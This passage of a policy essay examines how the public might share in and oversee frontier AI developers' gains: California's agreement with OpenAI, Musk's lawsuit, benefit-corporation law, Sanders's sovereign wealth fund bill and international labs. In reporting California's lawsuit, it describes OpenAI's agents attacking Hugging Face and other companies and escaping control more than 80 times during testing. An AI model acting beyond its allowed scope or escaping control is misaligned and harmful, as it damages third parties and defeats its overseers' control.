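The MOU sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. The simplest would be an order to keep the promise. Since the agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, the court might also order the nonprofit to use its control over the company. A member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken the MOU could complain to Bonta's office but could not enforce it.

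The state could also reopen the restructuring. It agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had supplied accurate information and left out nothing important, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI had concealed a much higher valuation, the attorney general could argue that the nonprofit received too little. California normally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over breaches of charitable trust. But OpenAI has sold billions of dollars of new shares since October 2025, and after a stock-market listing those shares could belong to thousands of investors who knew nothing of the problem. A court would therefore probably find it easier to award the Foundation more money or shares than to undo the transaction.

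The MOU helps the state spot some problems early. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice of certain major changes, and during that time the attorney general can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. Three weeks is enough time to ask a court for a temporary order, but not to value a company worth more than $1 trillion from scratch.

### California's later investigations

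The coalition of nonprofits kept pressing Bonta after the restructuring. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the deal, citing new evidence of possible governance failures, according to the Economic Security Project. Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which it called self-dealing by senior leaders.

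In July two members of the coalition, Bracy and Aguilar, wrote that Bonta's office had replied to a public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation covered. It might have been about the restructuring, but there is no public evidence that Bonta has accused OpenAI of misusing charitable assets or breaking the MOU. It was probably not about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack only a day before their article appeared.

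His office announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. Around the start of October it served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity. On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

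Bonta based the case on general state law instead of charity law. He says that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and that its tests were a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

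California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI earned in less than three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The total would be much larger if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could matter far more than the penalties. However, any penalty on the Foundation would come out of money already meant for the public's benefit.

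The state didn't need charity law for this case, so it could bring a similar one against a developer with no nonprofit. But the case concerns dangerous testing and misleading statements, and consumer law doesn't stop a company from honestly announcing that its shareholders will keep all the profits.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission in court. He had given about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. By the time of the trial he was claiming up to $134 billion.

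Musk first had to show that he had standing, a legal right to bring the case. If his donations were ordinary gifts, OpenAI owed him no special duty. If he had given them on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, they might have created a charitable trust that he could enforce. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, because she couldn't yet tell whether the donations were gifts or had created a trust. If a trust existed, she wrote, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract could not control whether a nonprofit converts.

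California's attorney general, Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His office said that Musk had not shown how the lawsuit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, and had led a group that offered to buy OpenAI's assets two months before Bonta's decision. The state's suspicion was reasonable, but a person with no stake in OpenAI's future would probably not have paid for years of litigation against it.

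Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the court in April 2025 to accept a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's case. Such a brief lets outsiders offer information without bringing a claim. The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit staff. Unlike Musk, they had no donations on which to base a claim of their own.

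In January 2026 the judge sent the main claims to trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) lists breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, and a claim that Microsoft had helped others breach their duties. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because he had given the money through an intermediary. The judge rejected this, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, though she found the evidence about the terms of his gifts unclear.

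Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so nobody has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust.

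Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that he would have difficulty, because the jury had decided a question of fact, namely when he should have known enough to sue, and substantial evidence supported its answer (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

The time limit makes donors less reliable as enforcers when a company changes gradually, as OpenAI did. It created its for-profit company in 2019, took larger investments over the next few years and restructured in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge, while one who waited until 2024 was told that the warning signs had appeared too long ago. Donors could avoid part of this problem by writing conditions into their gifts and naming the events that would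 breach them.

### Suing a public benefit corporation

People can't sue Anthropic or OpenAI's for-profit company for neglecting its public benefit just because they are meant to benefit from it. Under Delaware's statute, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the benefit. Only shareholders who own enough shares can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the company's purpose.

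In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough in any listed company worth more than $100 million.

| | OpenAI, while private | Anthropic, listed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $1.63 trillion (3 December 2026) |
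| 2% of the company | $25 billion | $32.6 billion |
| Smallest stake that allows a lawsuit | $25 billion | $2 million, or about 0.00012% |

Anthropic's listing therefore made the smallest stake sufficient to sue about 16,000 times cheaper than under the 2% test. At the record price of $122.18, 16,370 shares are enough, and 200 people with $10,000 each could reach the threshold together. A campaign group could buy the shares in order to sue, but it would normally have to buy them before it knew what it wanted to challenge, because shareholders suing on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision.

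The statute bases the right to sue on shares rather than votes, so the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the general vote doesn't stop anyone from suing. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust can't sue over the balance on its own, because its single share is far less than 2% of the company and has no market value. The trust would have to replace directors instead.

Winning a lawsuit is much harder than meeting the threshold to bring one. Suppose Anthropic's directors study a plan to give poor countries cheap access to Claude, take advice, and reject it because it would cost shareholders $5 billion. The statute protects their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the decision was so unreasonable that nobody of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A court would almost certainly not overturn the decision.

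If the shareholders did win, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Without a conflict of interest, failing to strike the balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says so, and Delaware lets companies protect directors from damages for lesser failures. The shareholders could still get a court order stopping or changing the decision, but the case would be expensive and might lower the value of their own shares. Other investors could use the same right to argue that a company gives away too much. A shareholder who disliked Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund could argue that the board had neglected shareholders' financial interests, although the directors' protection would apply there too.

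On safety questions, OpenAI has a special duty to consider only the mission. Because this isn't a duty to balance interests, the share-ownership threshold might not apply to a lawsuit over it, though the plaintiff would still have to be a shareholder. The attorneys general are therefore especially important at OpenAI, because they can act through the Foundation without owning shares. Anthropic has no controlling charity that would give them the same access.

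### How a company can drop the form

Until July 2020, a Delaware company needed the support of two-thirds of its shares to become a public benefit corporation or stop being one. The state then reduced this to a majority, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). It also ended the right of shareholders who opposed the change to have the company buy their shares at a price set by a court, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. Both changes made the form more attractive to adopt, but also easier to abandon.

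At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve any change to the company's mission and notify California first. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would be enough to approve a change if the charter requires only an ordinary majority, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose it. Boston 25 News reports that appointing or removing one of the trust's four directors also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders were expected to control. The trust's four-to-three majority may therefore be less secure than it appears.

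A developer can quietly give up its benefit corporation status, as Musk's xAI did. xAI formed as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, promising to have a positive effect on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its impact and have an outsider assess it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC investigation of state records, reported that xAI dropped this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

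Almost nobody noticed when xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation. The Los Angeles Times and Fortune both still described it as one in spring 2025, about a year after the change. A charity could not have changed in the same way, because its assets would have remained charitable. Benefit corporations have no such restriction, so xAI's owners kept the whole business and owed the public nothing for it.

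### What investors must learn about the mission

Delaware requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company doesn't have to show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it, although OpenAI has promised California a public report every year.

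Securities law requires more regular disclosure once a company sells shares to the public. A developer must describe important risks to investors, including the risk that its mission will reduce their profits, and the SEC or shareholders can sue if its statements are materially false. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that this transparency could be as powerful as the special features of Anthropic's structure. It also gives journalists and regulators more information. But the rules exist for investors, who may themselves gain from private capture.

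In July 2026, the coalition that had petitioned Bonta sent the SEC a letter asking it to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks, and what they could cost investors, before it lists. Bracy and Aguilar wanted the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI did so. They argued that many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity controls OpenAI. They also said the charity would be the first of its type to take a company it controls public.

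This is a sensible use of securities law, because investors who are told beforehand that safety may come before profit will find it harder to complain later that OpenAI misled them. But it could backfire if the answers frighten investors and OpenAI responds by weakening the Foundation's powers, though the Foundation would have to agree. The SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most valuable newly listed companies. OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially, and under the usual rules it need not publish them until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The coalition may have to wait until then to check whether the papers answer its questions.

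## Public stakes, taxes and other forms of ownership

A government can take part of a developer's gains without the company's agreement. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a developer with $100 billion of taxable profit owes $21 billion. This avoids relying on the company's promises but still requires an honest state. Officials could spend the money on their supporters, or use the state's shares in a developer to take control of an AI model for themselves.

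Financially, the corporate tax resembles a non-voting 21% stake in the company. On a taxable profit of $6 trillion it would raise $1.26 trillion, more than the $971 billion the same company would owe under the windfall clause's illustrative rates. But companies can lower their tax by deducting heavy spending, carrying forward old losses and booking profits in other countries. Like a windfall clause, the tax collects little from a loss-making company such as OpenAI, however much its shares are worth. A public stake would rise in value with those shares, and it could carry votes.

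### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The act would create a government-owned investment fund to hold half of the stock of the largest AI companies. Sanders argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The public resource he means is the books, code, art and conversations from which AI models learned.

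The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least ten trillion trillion calculations. It would cover chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business, an enormous task for Google.

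Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would reduce a 10% stake in the company to 5%. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. That restriction might prevent it from making several developers slow down together for safety.

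Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone received a payment.

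The source of the cash is also unclear. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and under the bill, payments may not require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Nvidia could afford large dividends, but OpenAI loses money and Anthropic does not expect to pay any in the foreseeable future.

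Sanders says that taxpayers would lose nothing if the AI boom collapsed. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if the companies lost half their value, the payments would eventually halve too, which would hurt people who had come to rely on them.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in its current form. BillTrack50 lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. An AFP report in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill "virtually no chance" of passing. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the leading AI proposals described in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) concern safety standards,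 independent evaluation and incident reports rather than public ownership.

### What would happen to the trust and the Foundation

The bill would weaken some of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. It would require each company to hand over shares from every class in exact proportion, whatever its charter says about issuing them.

Anthropic has one Class F share, which gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general vote. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second Class F share to the Treasury. The founders' company would then have about 25% of the general vote and the commission exactly 50%. Because some shareholders never vote, the commission would usually win votes.

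The same rule would give the commission a second Class T share, alongside the one that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the seven directors. If each share carried one vote, the trust and the commission would have to agree on those four, and the sitting directors would normally stay until they did. At OpenAI, the Foundation would likewise have to share its power to appoint directors, and its ownership stake would halve. The bill would end the founders' control of Anthropic but would also give a government body a veto over the people who are supposed to protect each company's mission. An amendment could exempt shares that carry no economic rights, but the founders would then keep their majority.

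### How large the payment could be

The yearly payment to each person is the public's share of the companies, multiplied by their value and the payout rate, and divided by the population. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $3 trillion. A half stake would be worth $1.5 trillion, and paying out 4% of that would provide $60 billion a year, or about $176 for each of 340 million Americans. Sanders gets a much larger figure because his fund would include half of the chip and cloud businesses and pay out 5%.

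| Combined value of the companies | Yearly payment per person from a 5% public stake | Yearly payment per person from a 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $18 | $176 |
| $14 trillion (the value implied by Sanders's estimate) | $82 | $824 |
| $100 trillion | $588 | $5,882 |
| $272 trillion | $1,600 | $16,000 |
| $650 trillion | $3,824 | $38,235 |

The table uses a payout of 4% throughout. A payment of $16,000 is close to the official poverty line for an American living alone. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, or about $38,000 per person if children are included. A half stake in the companies would pay that much only if the companies were worth about $650 trillion in total, more than five times the world's yearly output. Companies worth $3 trillion today would take about 30 years to reach that value if they grew by 20% a year.

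Equal payments would also redistribute income between households. At $38,235 a person, a family of four would receive about $153,000, while a surgeon living alone would lose most of their income. The government would lose the taxes it now collects on wages.

A higher payout rate would not help much, because a company can't go on paying out more than it earns. For a half share to replace wages, companies would have to distribute $26 trillion a year in profit, roughly four-fifths of current US output. If AI made the economy several times larger, profits on that scale would be possible, and each payment would buy more because goods would be cheaper. Until then, a public stake in AI companies could supplement wages but not replace them.

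### What Alaska and Norway did with oil

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the fund's principal unless voters change the constitution, but it can spend the investment earnings.

The dividend has much less protection. For decades it followed a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of its funding, and the next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs an appropriation like any other spending. Legislators now weigh it each year against schools and roads. The Sanders bill lists recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund Sanders proposes would have the same weakness, and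 no constitutional provision would protect its principal.

To test whether the dividend makes Alaskans work less, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no fall in the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. This may be because some people cut their hours while extra spending in local shops created jobs. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. These results are encouraging for small payments, but they provide little evidence about a society in which the payment is most people's main income.

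Norway saves its oil revenue in a much larger fund. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* puts its value at $2.3 trillion, or about $410,000 for each Norwegian. The government spends the fund's expected return through the ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens, under a guideline that parliament has broadly followed since 2001. That return is now estimated at 3% a year, which would be about $12,300 per person. Spending can exceed the guideline in a recession, and a parliamentary majority could abandon it, so the fund's main protection is political agreement.

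| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Royalties on the state's own oil | Taxes on oil companies and the state's own oilfields | New shares in AI companies |
| What the fund holds | Many kinds of assets | Shares, bonds and property, all abroad | Stock in AI companies |
| Who receives the payout | Residents and the state budget | The state budget | People in the US and public services, as Congress decides |
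| Protection of the principal | The constitution | Law and political agreement | Ordinary law |

Both funds started with something the public already owned and spread their money over many industries. Norway's fund may not own more than 10% of any listed company. A fund that held only AI stock would be far riskier, but its value would rise most if AI companies took over the income that people now earn, which is when people would need the payments. A diversified fund would make steadier payments but offer less insurance against that outcome.

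### Proposals from companies and economists

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a paper introduced on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, and would invest in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI. OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to finance it. The paper also suggested shifting taxation from wages towards capital gains, corporate income and automated labour. A critic at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

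OpenAI has since discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Sam Altman also suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5% stake was worth $62.5 billion, enough to pay each American about $7 a year. A voluntary stake would be only a promise until the shares changed hands, and OpenAI could ask for something in return, such as lighter regulation.

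Sanders also cites Anthropic as a supporter because it published the idea of national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic presented this as one of several policies to discuss, which falls short of endorsing a 50% tax. It has since planned its own fund, which the company would control.

Trump has called public stakes in AI companies a possible "partnership with the American public". TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put the equity into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

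Economists have mostly asked which tax would raise money with the least harm. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that AI could erode the two main sources of tax revenue, first wages and then human consumption. They think a tax on consumption could replace much of the tax on work while people still do most of the consuming. If AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources, for example to build more AI, governments would have to tax those systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, because a government that takes too much early leaves less to grow.

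João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a narrower conclusion in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, the government should tax robots while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the workforce, then stop once those workers retire, because younger people can choose other careers. That reasoning fails if AI eventually does every job, since there would be no other careers to choose.

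Taxes can raise public money from AI companies without giving officials shareholder votes. But they leave founders in control of the models, so they address only the financial side of private capture.

### Whether investors would stop investing

Investors would have good reason to put less money into American AI companies if Congress passed the Sanders bill. Suppose an investor could put $1 billion into a young developer and expects the stake to be worth $1.5 billion. If the developer will have to give the government half of its equity when it passes $200 million in receipts, the investor can expect only $750 million and will not invest.

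A one-time, unexpected tax on existing companies would do less harm, because it can't undo investments already made. But investors would fear another one. The Sanders tax would also fall on every company that later reached the threshold and on every new share, so it would keep discouraging investment. The threshold makes this worse, because a company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares.

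A government can take a large part of the profits without driving investors away. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, yet oil companies keep investing there, partly because the state also bears a large part of the cost. If the government takes 50% of the returns but also refunds 50% of the spending, the investor in the example above puts in $500 million of their own and gets back $750 million, the same 50% return as without the tax. The public receives half of the gain, but it also loses money when a project fails. So Sanders's promise that taxpayers can't lose is closely connected with the harm to investment.

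Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to push AI companies abroad and put American firms at a disadvantage. The bill would treat a company that moved its headquarters abroad as American if the same shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. It could do less about a new company that started and stayed in another country.

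Shareholders would also sue. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. Sanders calls his measure an excise tax, but judges might decide that a tax payable only by handing over half of a company is a seizure. A smaller stake the government bought, or received in exchange for cheap power or public land, would be much safer legally.

### The government as owner and regulator

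A government that owns part of an AI company earns less when it regulates that company strictly. The US government already has this problem in other industries. It has taken stakes in 41 companies since Trump's second term began, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compared the government to a referee who has "a personal stake in the teams". Congress has not approved this programme, although it did approve the bank rescues of 2008.

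The government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, and its stake was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from $61 billion earlier, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But Trump announced the deal days after demanding that Intel's chief executive resign, which casts doubt on whether Intel negotiated freely. Trump has also considered a public stake in Nvidia, in which he personally holds tens of millions of dollars of shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

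Ownership could influence voters as well as officials. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI stock, a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 10% would eventually cost each of them $100 a year. A family of four would lose $400, and the companies would cite that loss when opposing the rule. Norway has faced a similar problem. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical divestment rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

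A government that both owns shares in companies and regulates them can reduce the conflict of interest by holding small stakes in many companies and keeping the people who manage those stakes separate from the regulators. It can also hold non-voting shares. Corporate tax creates a milder conflict of the same kind, and governments still regulate companies that pay a lot of it.

### Capture by the ruling party

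Publicly owned shares that carry votes could help a ruling party take control of AI companies. Sanders tries to prevent this by limiting each party to four of the seven commissioners, giving commissioners five-year terms, and letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Commissioners also could not own shares in AI companies.

The appointment process is weaker than those rules suggest. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it would control every list and every appointment. It could fill four seats with its own members and the rest with sympathetic independents. The limits on dismissal might not survive a court challenge, since the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer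 Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

A commission loyal to the president would have half the votes at every large AI company. If a president wanted to use AI to seize power, the commission could elect directors who would give him privileged access to the models, and public ownership would then have enabled private capture. Letting the minority party write three of the lists would help, as would limiting the commission's votes to a few subjects. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, lets it veto certain decisions but not run the company.

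Giving the shares directly to citizens would put them further out of the government's reach, and Bessent's accounts for children would be a step towards this. But people who need money might sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many quickly sold them for little to managers and financiers. A rule against selling would prevent this, but somebody would still have to vote the shares on behalf of millions of small owners.

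### People in other countries

The Sanders bill would pay nothing to people outside the United States, although their writing helped train the models and their jobs are also at risk. Sanders's argument that AI's wealth comes from humanity's collective knowledge supports a claim by all of humanity, not just Americans. But the $60 billion that would pay each American $176 would pay each of the world's 8.2 billion people only about $7.

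Other governments can tax what American developers sell in their countries, but the United States can retaliate. Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. If a developer signed a windfall clause, it could pay people everywhere without their governments' help.

Nick Bostrom proposed another approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In his model, private companies develop AGI and anybody in the world, including foreign governments and pension funds, can buy their shares. The host country's government sets safety and security rules and collects taxes, while strong property rights protect foreign shareholders. Bostrom's case is largely practical. Companies and stock markets already exist, so the model needs no new treaty or laboratory. A country that owned part of the leading developer would also have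 less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

Anthropic's stock-market listing brings it closer to this model, but also shows two of the model's limits. First, Anthropic's founders and trust keep control however many shares foreigners buy, so investors abroad gain money but have little say in how the company is run. Second, shares go only to those who can pay. At Anthropic's early-December valuation, buying everyone on Earth an equal share of the company would cost about $199 per person, which is at least a sixth of the average annual income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Aid agencies or development banks could buy shares for the poorest countries, but Bostrom's model would not require it.

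Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government. If a developer came close to building AGI, the United States could freeze foreign-held shares, tax them heavily or take over the company. Bostrom's model in effect relies on a promise by the host country, which would be hardest to enforce when the shares became most valuable.

### A public or international laboratory

A government could avoid private shareholders by building advanced AI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. All the profits would be public, and officials who answer to an elected legislature would decide how to use the models. A national laboratory could also keep its work more secure than a company can. But the executive would directly control the strongest AI, so the danger of capture by a ruling party would be greater than with a public stake. Competing companies provide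 at least some check on one another and on the government.

An international laboratory would divide that control among countries. Its supporters often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. With no competitors, it could take as long as safety required, and its members could share the benefits. But if a few states gained control of it, nobody outside would have a comparable system to resist them with.

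Cost is a serious obstacle. CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic's contractual payments for a single year exceed $70 billion. Countries would have to pay for computing on that scale, persuade researchers to give up their shares, and agree on who decides what the models may do. Existing developers would be years ahead unless governments bought them or made them stop.

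In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested Intelsat as a different precedent. A group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it and voted in proportion to their stakes. The United States began with about 61%, which gave it a reason to join instead of building a network alone, and its share fell as more countries joined. Washington might accept an AI laboratory on these terms, but tying votes to investment would give poorer countries little influence at the start.

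Intelsat stayed in public hands for 37 years. In 2001 its member countries turned it into a private company.
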